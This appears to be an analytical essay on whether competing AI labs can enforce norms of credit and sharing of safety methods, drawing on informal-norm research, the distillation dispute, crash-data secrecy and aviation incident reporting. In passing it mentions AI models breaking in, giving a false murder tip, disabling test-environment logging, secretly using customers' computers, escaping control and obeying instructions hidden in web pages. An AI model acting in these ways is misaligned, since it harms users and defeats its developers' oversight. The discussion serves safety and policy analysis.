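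Pham contrasts Ostrovsky with Jordan Paris, who performed other comedians' jokes on an Australian television talent show. Paris wanted a career in stand-up, and it collapsed as soon as people found out. An Australian comedy manager told Pham that working with Paris would damage the manager's own reputation, which is the kind of bystander punishment Bendor and Swistak's theory requires. Ostrovsky's copying was visible and comedians agreed that it was wrong, but they controlled nothing he needed. He relied on followers and advertisers, and his followers mostly didn't care who had written the jokes.

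One comedian repeatedly complained to a multimillion-dollar aggregator and got no direct reply. After he went to the press, the aggregator credited him on Facebook, but by then the post was three weeks old and thousands of newer posts had followed it. Credit for a safety technique stays valuable much longer, because researchers read and cite a good paper for years.

Comedians can sometimes put pressure on aggregators through advertisers. In 2019 they urged the public to stop following the accounts of another aggregator, Jerry Media, and the television channel Comedy Central stopped advertising on them. The founder then promised to get authors' permission before posting their work. He didn't need comedians' respect, but he depended on advertisers, including one that needed comedians. A reckless AI developer that ignores its rivals may likewise depend on corporate customers who listen to those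 rivals.

Fashion designers have had less success. They lost their strongest sanction when the Supreme Court outlawed their Guild's boycott in 1941. A mass-market clothing chain can now copy a design from photographs of a fashion show and sell a cheap version within weeks. American copyright law protects the print on a dress but generally not the cut. Dozens of designers, including Diane von Furstenberg and Anna Sui, sued the chain Forever 21, often over prints, and it typically settled and continued as before.

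Such copying is easy to detect because the copies are displayed in shop windows. But the chains don't need designers' goodwill, and their customers want the cheaper dress. Because designers constantly borrow from each other, they also disagree about what they owe one another and find it hard to shame outsiders for copying. The legal scholars Kal Raustiala and Christopher Sprigman argued in 2006 that copying helps the industry, since a look that everybody wears soon seems dated and people buy the next one.

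In 1997 and 1998, the American network Fox broadcast specials in which a masked magician showed how well-known illusions worked. He was Val Valentino, a Las Vegas professional, and other magicians condemned him. But Fox wanted viewers and did not need magicians' approval, and it could offer Valentino a far larger audience than his colleagues could take away. Punishing him also could not make the methods secret again. A lab that leaked a rival's jailbreak would do the same sort of irreversible damage, so a norm protecting dangerous information has to prevent the first breach as well as deter later ones.

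The magician Teller, of Penn and Teller, performs an illusion in which he cuts the shadow of a rose and the petals fall from the real flower. In 2012 a European performer, Gerard Dogge, posted a video of a very similar trick and offered to sell it. Teller tried to settle privately and sued when that failed. In 2014 a federal court in Nevada ruled for him because he had registered the illusion in 1983 as a dramatic pantomime. It awarded him $15,000 in damages and about half a million dollars in legal costs.

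The magicians' sanctions had failed because Dogge could sell to people who had never heard of their norms, but Teller could fall back on a legal right. Richman's *Norms and Law* distinguishes private settlements that work because both sides have credible legal rights from informal order that works without such rights. Labs have such rights when they exchange warnings under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but not when a rival uses their published safety technique without credit. No law requires the credit, so if shame fails, the inventors have nothing else to try.

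In roller derby, a contact sport on skates, skaters compete under stage names, usually puns, and by custom no two should have the same one. The legal scholar David Fagundes described in 2012 how skaters enforced this norm themselves instead of using trademark law. The norm changed as the sport grew, but it didn't collapse. When there were only a few leagues, skaters could keep track of the names in use. As the sport spread, they came to depend on the Master Roster, a written register that volunteers ran, with rules on how different a new name must be and on getting permission from whoever had a similar one first.

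The first condition, that members know one another, no longer held once the group had grown. The register made up for this by letting skaters who didn't know one another see when their names clashed, but it took a lot of unpaid work. Labs could keep a similar register of published safety techniques, with dates and inventors. This would take much less work because there are far fewer labs and methods than skaters. It would help inventors get credit, but it would not include unpublished techniques.

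### Newcomers and dissenters

A norm can meet all five conditions and still be bad. Strandburg (2009), in *Who's in the Club?*, asks why comedians punish the theft of other comedians' jokes. A comedian who respects the norm keeps his own jokes but can't use anyone else's, so he may not benefit overall. She suggests that the norm benefits established comedians by keeping others out. Only people who can keep producing new material can compete, so fewer comedians share the audience, and their better material helps comedy compete with other entertainment. The most famous comedians can ignore the norm because they no longer depend on the clubs.

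Strandburg admits that her explanation is a bit of a "Just So Story" and that she has no direct evidence for it. She thinks the barrier may do little harm in comedy, since people who dislike the prices or the jokes can easily find other entertainment. She is more worried about professions such as medicine and law, where customers have fewer alternatives. AI is probably closer to those. If respectable labs expect one another to publish hundreds of pages of test results with every model, the expense will hardly affect Google but might burden a small company. The expectation could still be worth having if the tests catch real dangers, but the established labs are poor judges of that when the expectation also protects them from competition. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made much the same complaint about the standards body they proposed.

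Jennifer Rothman, another legal scholar who replied to Oliar and Sprigman, defended the value of dissent. A trade's customs tend to reflect the interests of its dominant members, and those who disagree risk exclusion. A comedian who sincerely thinks reworking old jokes is an art gets the same treatment as a joke thief, with no judge to hear the argument. Something similar could happen with the proposal that labs avoid training that makes their models' written reasoning unreadable. If a researcher had good evidence that some forbidden kind of training made models safer, but rivals shamed any lab that tried it, nobody would find out whether the researcher was right.

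*What's So Private about Private Ordering* criticises scholars of informal order for overlooking how incentives differ among members of a group. The criticism applies even within one lab, where publishing a method may benefit a safety researcher but hurt a sales manager.

Bendor and Swistak proved that some stable norms leave everyone worse off than they could be, although better norms tend to be more robust. Labs could, for instance, settle on never commenting on one another's accidents. They would fully meet the fourth condition if they shunned any lab that spoke out and any lab that supported it.

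### How the labs score

| Condition | Evidence that labs meet it | Evidence that they don't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few and stable members | The Forum has six members, which commit to at least three years of support | SpaceX and the Chinese labs are outside; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all date from 2023 | Met inside the Forum, not beyond it |
| Visible breaches | Technical reports show who cites whom; labs can test each other's released models | Outsiders rarely see a withheld technique or a hidden incident | Partly met for credit, not for the rest |
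| Sanctions that hurt | Labs compete for researchers, many of whom care about safety | The leading lab needs its rivals' help least; some outsiders never had it | Partly met |
| Third-party enforcement | Researchers at rival labs criticised xAI in 2025 over a missing safety report | Companies seldom punish on another's behalf, and a joint boycott could be illegal | Weak |
| A shared view of what is owed | Labs generally accept that published work deserves credit | They have no agreed duty to share techniques, and they disagree in practice about copying outputs | Met for credit, not for sharing |

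The scores are judgements, and a norm can fail on one condition alone. The norm of giving credit scores best, but even breaches of that norm may be hard to detect. Suppose one lab publishes its method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests in a less common language, and a rival uses it without giving credit. The rival's model will get better at refusing in that language, but several methods could have that effect, so testing the model can't show which one was used. The inventors might recognise their work in a detailed technical report or hear about it from someone who changed jobs, though that person would risk breaking a confidentiality agreement. Developers that publish their models' weights and describe their training, several of them Chinese, are easier to check, so the most secretive labs are the least exposed to accusations of using work without credit.

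Hidden incidents are even harder to detect. If Anthropic had kept quiet about its models' break-ins and the false murder tip, its rivals could have gossiped about them only if an employee had talked. Outside auditors may help, but only at labs that show them the right records.

A missing safety report is easy to notice. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without the report that leading labs usually publish. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in public, one calling the launch reckless, although the omission hadn't harmed either of their companies. xAI published a report the following month, though it may have planned to all along. OpenAI and Google had also released models that year with the report late or missing. Still, the public criticism of xAI is about as close as labs have come to the way comedians shun someone who steals a colleague's jokes.

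Labs could use this difference to make hidden duties visible. For example, they could all expect one another to publish a statement every three months, listing any serious incidents or stating that there were none. Other labs would quickly notice if one published nothing. A lab that lied would need every employee who knew the truth to stay silent, and those employees would find it easier to object to a false statement than to their lab's failure to mention an incident.

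Losing researchers is probably the sanction that hurts a lab most. Tech Brew's *AI’s biggest rivals unite against China*, which reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were cooperating, described them as companies that would typically be poaching each other's engineers. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had come second to new products, and joined Anthropic. Antitrust law is no obstacle when a researcher decides alone where to work, because nobody has organised a boycott.

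When researchers punish a careless lab by leaving, the lab loses the people who objected to the carelessness, which may make the next breach easier. A rich company can also pay people enough to overlook its reputation. And researchers can only react to what they know, so they are more likely to punish a lab for breaking a public promise than for withholding a technique from rivals.

The threat of exclusion from exchange deters some labs less than others. Fauchart and von Hippel note that people who don't need a group's rewards conform less, and that these are often its most eminent members or low-status members who don't intend to stay. The lab with the best safety research has the least to learn from the others, and its methods are the ones they most want. A start-up that expects to be sold within two years won't worry much about being excluded after that.

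Besides rival labs, outsiders include people who download a model with published weights, remove its safeguards and offer the result to others. Anyone can do this, and many of these people work alone or under false names. They have no Forum membership to lose and no researchers to recruit, so a norm among labs has as little influence on them as the comedians' norm had on an aggregator.

### The distillation dispute

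The labs' dispute over distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is about copying rather than hoarding, but it strains all five conditions and has produced the clearest joint response so far.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three American companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such attempts. The report relied on unnamed sources and called the collaboration rare. The Forum's members had signed an agreement on sharing information about threats a year earlier, so the three companies already had some trust to build on.

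The labs had good reason to share what they knew. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on a large scale. According to the agencies, these firms spread their requests over several providers, and over resellers that hide the customer's identity, so that no single company sees the whole campaign. If one route closes, the requests switch automatically to another. A lab that looks only at its own records may see a few thousand unremarkable accounts, but labs and cloud companies that compared records could see that the accounts belong together. The agencies recommend that they do so.

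Shared detection makes breaches more visible, but a lab blocking accounts that a rival has reported is not clear evidence of third-party enforcement. The agencies list variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models that Chinese firms copied, so the American companies were all victims. A lab that blocks the accounts is protecting its own product, just as a chef who refuses a likely copier may only be protecting his own recipe. Nobody has yet tested whether Google would spend money to stop a breach that harmed only Anthropic.

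The companies also have few sanctions left. They can withhold access from a customer who depends on it, but according to the agencies, Chinese firms were already getting around rules that barred them from American models. They can also shame a firm publicly. Anthropic named Moonshot in February, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI accused the same company of wide-scale distillation. If OpenAI was describing activity after February, being named did not deter Moonshot.

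Shame works only if bystanders believe the accusation, and here they have to take much of it on trust. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. The agencies also say that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies may have got only the dates wrong, and several American companies and agencies have independently reported the same sort of campaign. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole, though the agencies call it the core of these firms' strategy.

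The online forum that judged the Melbourne chef had photographs as evidence, but the evidence for distillation is in private records of customers' activity. A lab can't publish those records without exposing its customers and showing copiers how it detects them. A page on the dispute from Fudan University, in Shanghai, refers to "so-called" adversarial distillation and notes that Anthropic's announcement also argued for American limits on chip exports to China. A Chinese researcher could reasonably suspect that the accusation served a political purpose, even if it was true.

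The fifth condition is even further from being met. On 30 April, Elon Musk, who founded xAI, admitted while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had used OpenAI's technology to help build its own models (The Sun Daily, *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models*, 2026). According to TechRound, his answer was "partly", and he also said, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* notes that people in the industry had widely assumed that American labs did this to one another.

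Musk had an obvious interest in making the practice sound normal, and he didn't say how much xAI had copied. The Chinese campaigns may have been far larger, and they involved false accounts. Even so, the joint effort that Bloomberg Law described was aimed at Chinese competitors, and five months after the testimony SpaceX signed the White House accord alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A comedian who admitted under oath to using a rival's material could not expect to perform alongside that rival five months later. Like fashion designers, the American labs object when outsiders copy, although at least one of the labs has done it too.

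Some defences against distillation could also hamper safety research. The agencies advise labs to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. An academic who opens an account and sends thousands of strange prompts to test a model's safeguards would look much like someone trying to copy it. If the lab then altered the model's answers, the academic might unknowingly publish false results. Labs could avoid this by registering outside researchers in advance, though a researcher who wants to test a model without warning its maker would not want to register.

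The dispute may also make it harder to bring the Chinese labs into any exchange. DeepSeek credited Anthropic for constitutional AI, so it evidently follows some scientific norms even though it has nothing at stake in the Forum. But an American lab that finds a jailbreak affecting Moonshot's models has no shared channel for reporting it to Moonshot, and both companies have less reason to set one up after the accusations.

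## Does sharing a safety method give away an advantage or a danger?

An American lab that warned Moonshot about a jailbreak would be helping a company it accuses of copying. Even among friendlier rivals, a lab that shares safety work can lose customers, speed up a competitor's research or help an attacker. But sharing can also protect the lab, because an accident at one lab may hurt them all.

### Crash data that nobody shares

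The best evidence on whether sharing hurts a company commercially comes from the self-driving car industry. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked why companies in that industry rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes, even though the records could help competitors prevent similar incidents. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations. Most were engineers or researchers at car makers and driving-technology firms, and one was a professor.

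All of them saw the benefits of sharing. One complained that test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area collect the same data over and over. They didn't think privacy was a serious obstacle, since most companies already blur people's faces, and they thought existing tools could handle the volume of data.

They worried about how much a competitor could learn from the records. A company's choice of which events to save shows what it considers dangerous. One team, for example, searches for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist often ends up there after a collision. The format and labels of the data reveal the design of sensors and software, sometimes including prototypes the company hasn't released. The records also show where the cars fail, and may raise questions about legal blame.

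Preparing the data is expensive too. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label it. Interviewees agreed that road safety is a public good, but considered the knowledge they had extracted from the data their company's property.

"Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage," one of them said. They can't all be right about how far ahead they are. A company that overrates its own data will overestimate what it would lose by sharing and underestimate what it would get in return. As a result, some trades that would benefit both sides never happen.

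Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledge that these people may be unusually willing to talk, so the industry as a whole may be even more secretive. The sample also reflects a Western point of view. The interviews record what employees fear but don't show that any company lost business because it shared.

AI labs have similar reasons to worry about sharing training data. If a lab shared the artificial conversations it used to teach its model to refuse dangerous requests in a less common language, a rival could see which requests the model had failed to refuse and which ones the lab considers dangerous. A written description of the method would reveal much less.

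The study suggests ways to share knowledge without sharing the data. Car companies could build a common set of simulated road scenes where crashes are likely, and each could test its own software on them. AI labs can share safety tests in the same way. Some interviewees' companies were also working on federated learning, in which each company trains a common model on its own data and shares only the improved model. Several interviewees said they would more readily share with academics, who bring prestige and don't compete with them.

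### Do AI customers pay for safety?

A self-driving car that keeps crashing is useless, and regulators can take it off the road. AI labs can sell a model without first proving it is safe, so the comparison with cars works best for the kinds of safety that customers notice.

By 2026, doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were holding back their adoption by businesses. A lab that can stop its agents from obeying instructions hidden in a web page therefore has a selling point.

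Customers have much less reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe. If an AI system caused a global disaster, a customer would suffer whether or not it had bought from the lab responsible. A customer that cared about everyone's safety might even prefer a lab that gave its safety methods away, because that would make other labs' models safer too. Unfortunately, many methods both benefit individual customers and reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, a method for catching a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own ends would save the customer money and might also reveal a model that was escaping control.

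Even for everyday errors, the market may reward a lab for only part of what its safety work is worth. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies will pay more for a safer model, but they bargain over the fee, so the provider collects only part of the benefit and may invest too little. Suppose an improvement would save the agencies 10 but raise the provider's fees by only 5. The provider won't spend 7 on it, even though the provider and agencies together would gain 3.

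This is mildly encouraging for sharing, because a lab that can't charge the full value of a safety method has less to lose when a rival gets it. But Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it can't show how many customers would switch to a safer competitor. It is also pure theory, with no data on what customers pay.

### How an alignment method made chatbots useful

Sharing a safety method can also help people build more powerful AI. The standard example is training on human feedback, a method that OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published in 2017.

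To train a chatbot this way, a lab has people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), so an answer that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. The lab then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

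A model trained only on internet text tends to continue whatever someone types, and may respond to a question with more questions. Training with human feedback got models to follow instructions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT came out later that year.

This would have been hard to foresee in 2017, when one of the method's best-known results was a simulated robot that had learned to do a backflip. A reviewer looking for research too dangerous to publish would probably have allowed its publication. People still disagree about whether publishing it did more good than harm.

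*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback was the largest category, at 39%, and there were no papers on controlling models that might be working against their developers. Labs therefore do publish safety research that has commercial value, although the count doesn't measure how much research of each kind they kept to themselves.

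Research on oversight could follow the same path as human feedback. As models improve, people find it harder to judge their work, so researchers are trying methods such as having two copies of a model argue while a person decides which one is right. A lab could use a good method to catch a deceptive model, but also to train models on tasks that were previously too hard for people to grade, which would give it a better product.

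Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is more disputed. Delaney and colleagues consider it relatively unproblematic to publish. They worry more about publishing research on resisting attacks, because it could show attackers which defences they have to beat.

### The case for publishing less

Some safety researchers think that interpretability research will eventually have to become secret too, because someone who understands why a model works can probably make it work better. They admit that secrecy slows research and keeps newcomers out, and they would much rather see research aimed directly at capabilities become private first. But they expect the field to find ways to make models more powerful before it learns enough to make them safe.

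One proposal is a network of researchers at different organisations who share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Its members would keep much of the benefit of openness.

Others would publish almost nothing about AI. They care most about whether people learn to control superhuman AI before anyone builds it. Far more people and money go into building it, so a finding that is useful for both purposes will usually help the builders more. They also think safety research depends more on steps that must be done in order, so extra staff can't make up for lost time. They conclude that a researcher should ask whether a result helps safety more than capabilities, and that even a slightly greater benefit to capabilities is a reason not to publish.

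Defenders of openness reply that it is hard to come up with an idea that advances capabilities. The field has many clever ideas, most of which fail, and busy researchers ignore new ones without strong evidence that they work. This argument is reassuring about an independent researcher's blog post, but less so about a frontier lab's paper, which may include such evidence from a full-sized model.

They also argue that people think badly when they are afraid to discuss how AI works, because nobody corrects their mistakes. And somebody has to decide who is trustworthy enough to join the network, which is awkward when the members are competing companies.

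A trusted network would be difficult to run across rival labs. A researcher who learns why a model reasons well can't forget it when her employer asks her to improve a product. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement has a similar weakness, because outsiders can't check whether members keep to the permitted uses. That weakness matters little for a jailbreak, which has few other uses, but it might matter a great deal for a new oversight method.

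### When a rival's accident is everyone's problem

A lab has to weigh these costs against the danger of leaving its rivals unsafe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing towards AI that surpasses human experts. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. If the labs are equally risky, two-thirds of the danger to each one comes from its rivals.

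We can use this set-up to estimate how much sharing reduces the risk. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the race, and each of the three labs contributes a third of H. Suppose one lab has a method that halves the hazard of any lab that uses it. H falls by a sixth if only that lab uses the method, and by half if all three do.

| Chance of catastrophe without the method | If one lab uses it | If all three use it | Most the inventor should give up to share it |
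|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69% | 50% | 37% of its future value |
| 25% | 21% | 13% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The 75% comes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which Gan uses as an illustration, not an estimate. If a lab's leaders believed the risk was 75%, they should share even if doing so cost them a third of the company. If they thought it was 1%, almost any commercial loss would outweigh the benefit. Much of the disagreement about what labs can afford to share is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is.

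The table assumes that labs don't change their pace, but safer methods may lead them to speed up. In one of Gan's cases, safety research becomes 25% more productive. At the old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%, but the labs speed up and it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements in the paper, better safety research still helps, but faster racing cancels 26–34% of the gain.

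The model also gives a reason to worry less about sharing dual-use research. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research added. The labs would then slow down as much as if they had agreed to, and the race would take about 69 months instead of 18. On this reasoning, sharing a safety method that also improves performance may make racing less tempting. But the result depends on complete and immediate publication. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, and it covers loss of control but not attackers who would use the findings to do harm.

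A leading lab may have another selfish reason to share. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and a level of safety knowledge that rises steadily. In the model, the firm behind always races, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe and then waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. If sharing made safety knowledge grow faster, the leader could start advancing again sooner, but the model doesn't test this because it fixes the rate of growth.

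Smaller accidents give labs a reason not to share safety methods. If one lab's agent deletes a customer's files, the customer may move to a competitor, which profits from the failure. Labs share a loss only when an accident is bad enough to frighten the public or bring in stricter rules for everyone.

Insurance could make labs care about smaller accidents too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because they pay for it up front and others share the benefits. One possible response is to require AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. That would in effect push them into a joint venture on safety research. Because they would pay for one another's accidents, each would have a financial reason to tell the others how to avoid them.

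### Warnings that speed up a rival

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce the problem that a lab that warns people about a dangerous ability also tells its competitors it may have built a very capable model.

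In Ding's model, a lab finds proof of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. A warning helps defenders protect themselves, which makes an accident that would hurt both labs less likely. But a rival also sees the warning, and may speed up its research if it thinks the first lab is far enough ahead. Advanced labs have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

Suppose that 60% of labs that find such a danger are advanced, and that the rival will speed up only if it thinks the lab has at least a 40% chance of being advanced. A warning is worth 2.8 to the lab, and preparing it costs between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 2. The second column adds a government reward of 1.4 for each warning.

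| | No reward | Reward of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an advanced lab gives a warning | 8% | 12% |
| Chance that a less advanced lab does | 18% | 27% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that a dangerous finding leads to a warning and a faster rival | 6% | 13.5% |

If the rival never sped up in response to a warning, 28% of each kind of lab would give one even without a reward. If it always sped up, no advanced lab would give a warning, so the rival would have no reason to speed up. The rival therefore speeds up only some of the time. The reward produces 50% more warnings but more than doubles the chance of setting off a faster race.

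Ding also finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even after counting the rival's acceleration, if a lab's only reason to give them is to make the shared accident less likely. The acceleration harms the lab too, so it warns only when the protection outweighs that harm. But a reward can lead labs to give warnings that do more harm than good. Governments that subsidise safety research should therefore be careful about also paying for warnings.

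How strongly real labs react to each other is uncertain. OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools soon after Anthropic's announcement, but the programme had existed since February. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. OpenAI also reported starting work on a famous mathematics problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

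In the model, adding a narrower, confidential channel makes the rival react less to each public warning. The Frontier Model Forum may be a poor choice for that channel, because its members are the rivals a lab wouldn't want to alert. A lab could instead tell a government body and the people who can fix the problem.

Labs can also share test results in less detail. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) cautioned that results from an unreleased model might lead competitors to rush their own products and cut back on safety. It suggested high reporting thresholds, so that others learn that a model has crossed a danger line without seeing its exact scores.

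### What even hostile rivals can share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes from this that if one state solves alignment and shares the solution, others will probably adopt it. But alignment methods may be harder to separate from the rest of an AI system than a lock is from a bomb.

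*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four risks of such cooperation. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

They judged two areas the easiest. The first is verification, such as checking how much computing power a company used to train a model. This mostly confirms claims the company has already made, although inspectors in a data centre might see more than they should. The second is common protocols, including an agreed definition of an AI incident, because these mainly record what everyone already knows.

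Joint tests and shared infrastructure are harder. To test a model properly, researchers look for ways to draw out its best performance, and those methods can also improve the product. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their systems. Tests for hacking or weapons may also expose national secrets, while tests for false or biased answers usually don't. Tests in many languages suit cooperation because no country has all the expertise they require. American and Chinese labs could each check how the other's models handle dangerous requests in languages they know well.

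Bucknall and colleagues had governments in mind, and they don't claim to have found the best areas for cooperation. American labs have less need than governments to hide national secrets from one another, but they have more direct commercial reasons for secrecy.

The table below applies these arguments to the main kinds of safety knowledge. The ratings are judgements, and the right channel can change. For instance, labs can publish a jailbreak once they have fixed the weakness. "Members" means labs in a group like the Forum. A lab outside the group should still get a direct warning if its own model is in danger.

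| What a lab could share | Commercial cost | Misuse risk | Benefit to others | Best channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Low, unless the training data goes with it | Low | High | Public |
| Technique: oversight method that also improves the product | High | Mainly faster capability research | High | Members, for safety use only |
| Evaluation: test of everyday behaviour, or a common rating scale | Low | Low | High, if everyone uses it | Public |
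| Evaluation: way of drawing out weapons-related abilities | Moderate | High | High, but for few people | Authority only |
| Evaluation: result showing that an unreleased model is dangerous | High, because it reveals progress | Moderate | High for defenders | Authority, and defenders who can act on it |
| Vulnerability: jailbreak that still works | Low | High | High for labs with the same weakness | Members |
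| Incident report: cause and remedy | Moderate, mostly embarrassment | Low once fixed | High | Public |
| Incident report: victims' names and unfixed weaknesses | Moderate | High | Low, except for those affected | Authority only, after telling the victims |

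## Do reporting duties weaken voluntary sharing?

Labs should send some safety information to an authority and some to each other, so reporting and sharing have to work alongside each other. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a reporting duty, companies "will rationally limit what they share". Supporters of binding rules reply that voluntary exchange works only when it is backed by law.

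The Forum's brief gives no example of this happening, but one is easy to imagine. Suppose a lab tells the others that its model found a way to switch off the logging in a test environment. A second lab could search its own records for the same behaviour. If it found a case that met New York's definition of a critical incident, from January it would have 72 hours to report it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the first lab not to send the warning and the second not to search its records.

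We can model a lab's decision to disclose a problem with a simple inequality. Let b be what the lab gains by disclosing, p the chance that disclosure leads to a penalty, and F the size of that penalty. If the law also punishes silence, let q be the chance that someone discovers the concealment and S the resulting penalty. The lab discloses if b + qS is greater than pF.

Suppose b = 1, p = 10% and F = 20. Without a duty to report, the lab stays silent, because disclosing would gain it 1 and lose it an expected 2. If an immunity cuts F to 5, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the lab discloses. It also discloses if F stays at 20 but the law sets a penalty of 30 for concealment, with a 5% chance of discovery, because b + qS is then 2.5, which exceeds the expected loss of 2. But if the same law makes every disclosure public and p rises to 20%, the expected loss is 4 and the lab stays silent.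 Other industries have tried most of these combinations.

### Why pilots write to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

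The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report anything that seems unsafe. The reports go to the space agency NASA, which can't punish the people who file them. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its own enforcement role would keep people from trusting the system.

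NASA deletes whatever could identify the people involved. It also sends the part of the form with the reporter's name back to the reporter, stamped with the time, as a receipt. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what the receipt is worth. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report or use it in an enforcement case. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

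1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the crash investigators, with the reporter's name still on them.

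Airlines have a separate legal duty to report. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of any accident, meaning a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The operator must do the same for certain serious incidents, including a fire in flight, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing on a taxiway. The rules define these terms closely, so a broken finger doesn't count as a serious injury, nor a dent in the aircraft's skin as substantial damage.

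Mandatory and voluntary reporting systems can cover the same event. If an airline pilot lands on a taxiway by mistake, the airline must tell the NTSB, and the pilot can also report it to NASA. The FAA states that a report to NASA does not replace any report the law requires.

Voluntary reporting to NASA has grown alongside these duties, from about 400 reports a month at first to generally more than 10,000 a month by 2026. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports in 2023. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted cross that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather.

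These numbers show that a duty and a voluntary channel can coexist, but they don't show how many reports NASA would receive without the duty. Some of the growth must come from online forms and from pilots who want the receipt as insurance. Even in aviation, about a third of European pilots who answered one questionnaire, and about half of Australian pilots who answered another, said they had failed to report safety information to their airline or had reported too little.

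### What happened in Denmark

Denmark comes closer to a test, because it changed its rules twice in four years. Before 1997, pilots' reports went to the aviation authority with no legal protection against prosecution or release to the press. In 1997, a freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal what some reports said. Christensen (2007) writes in *Learning from Incidents* that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

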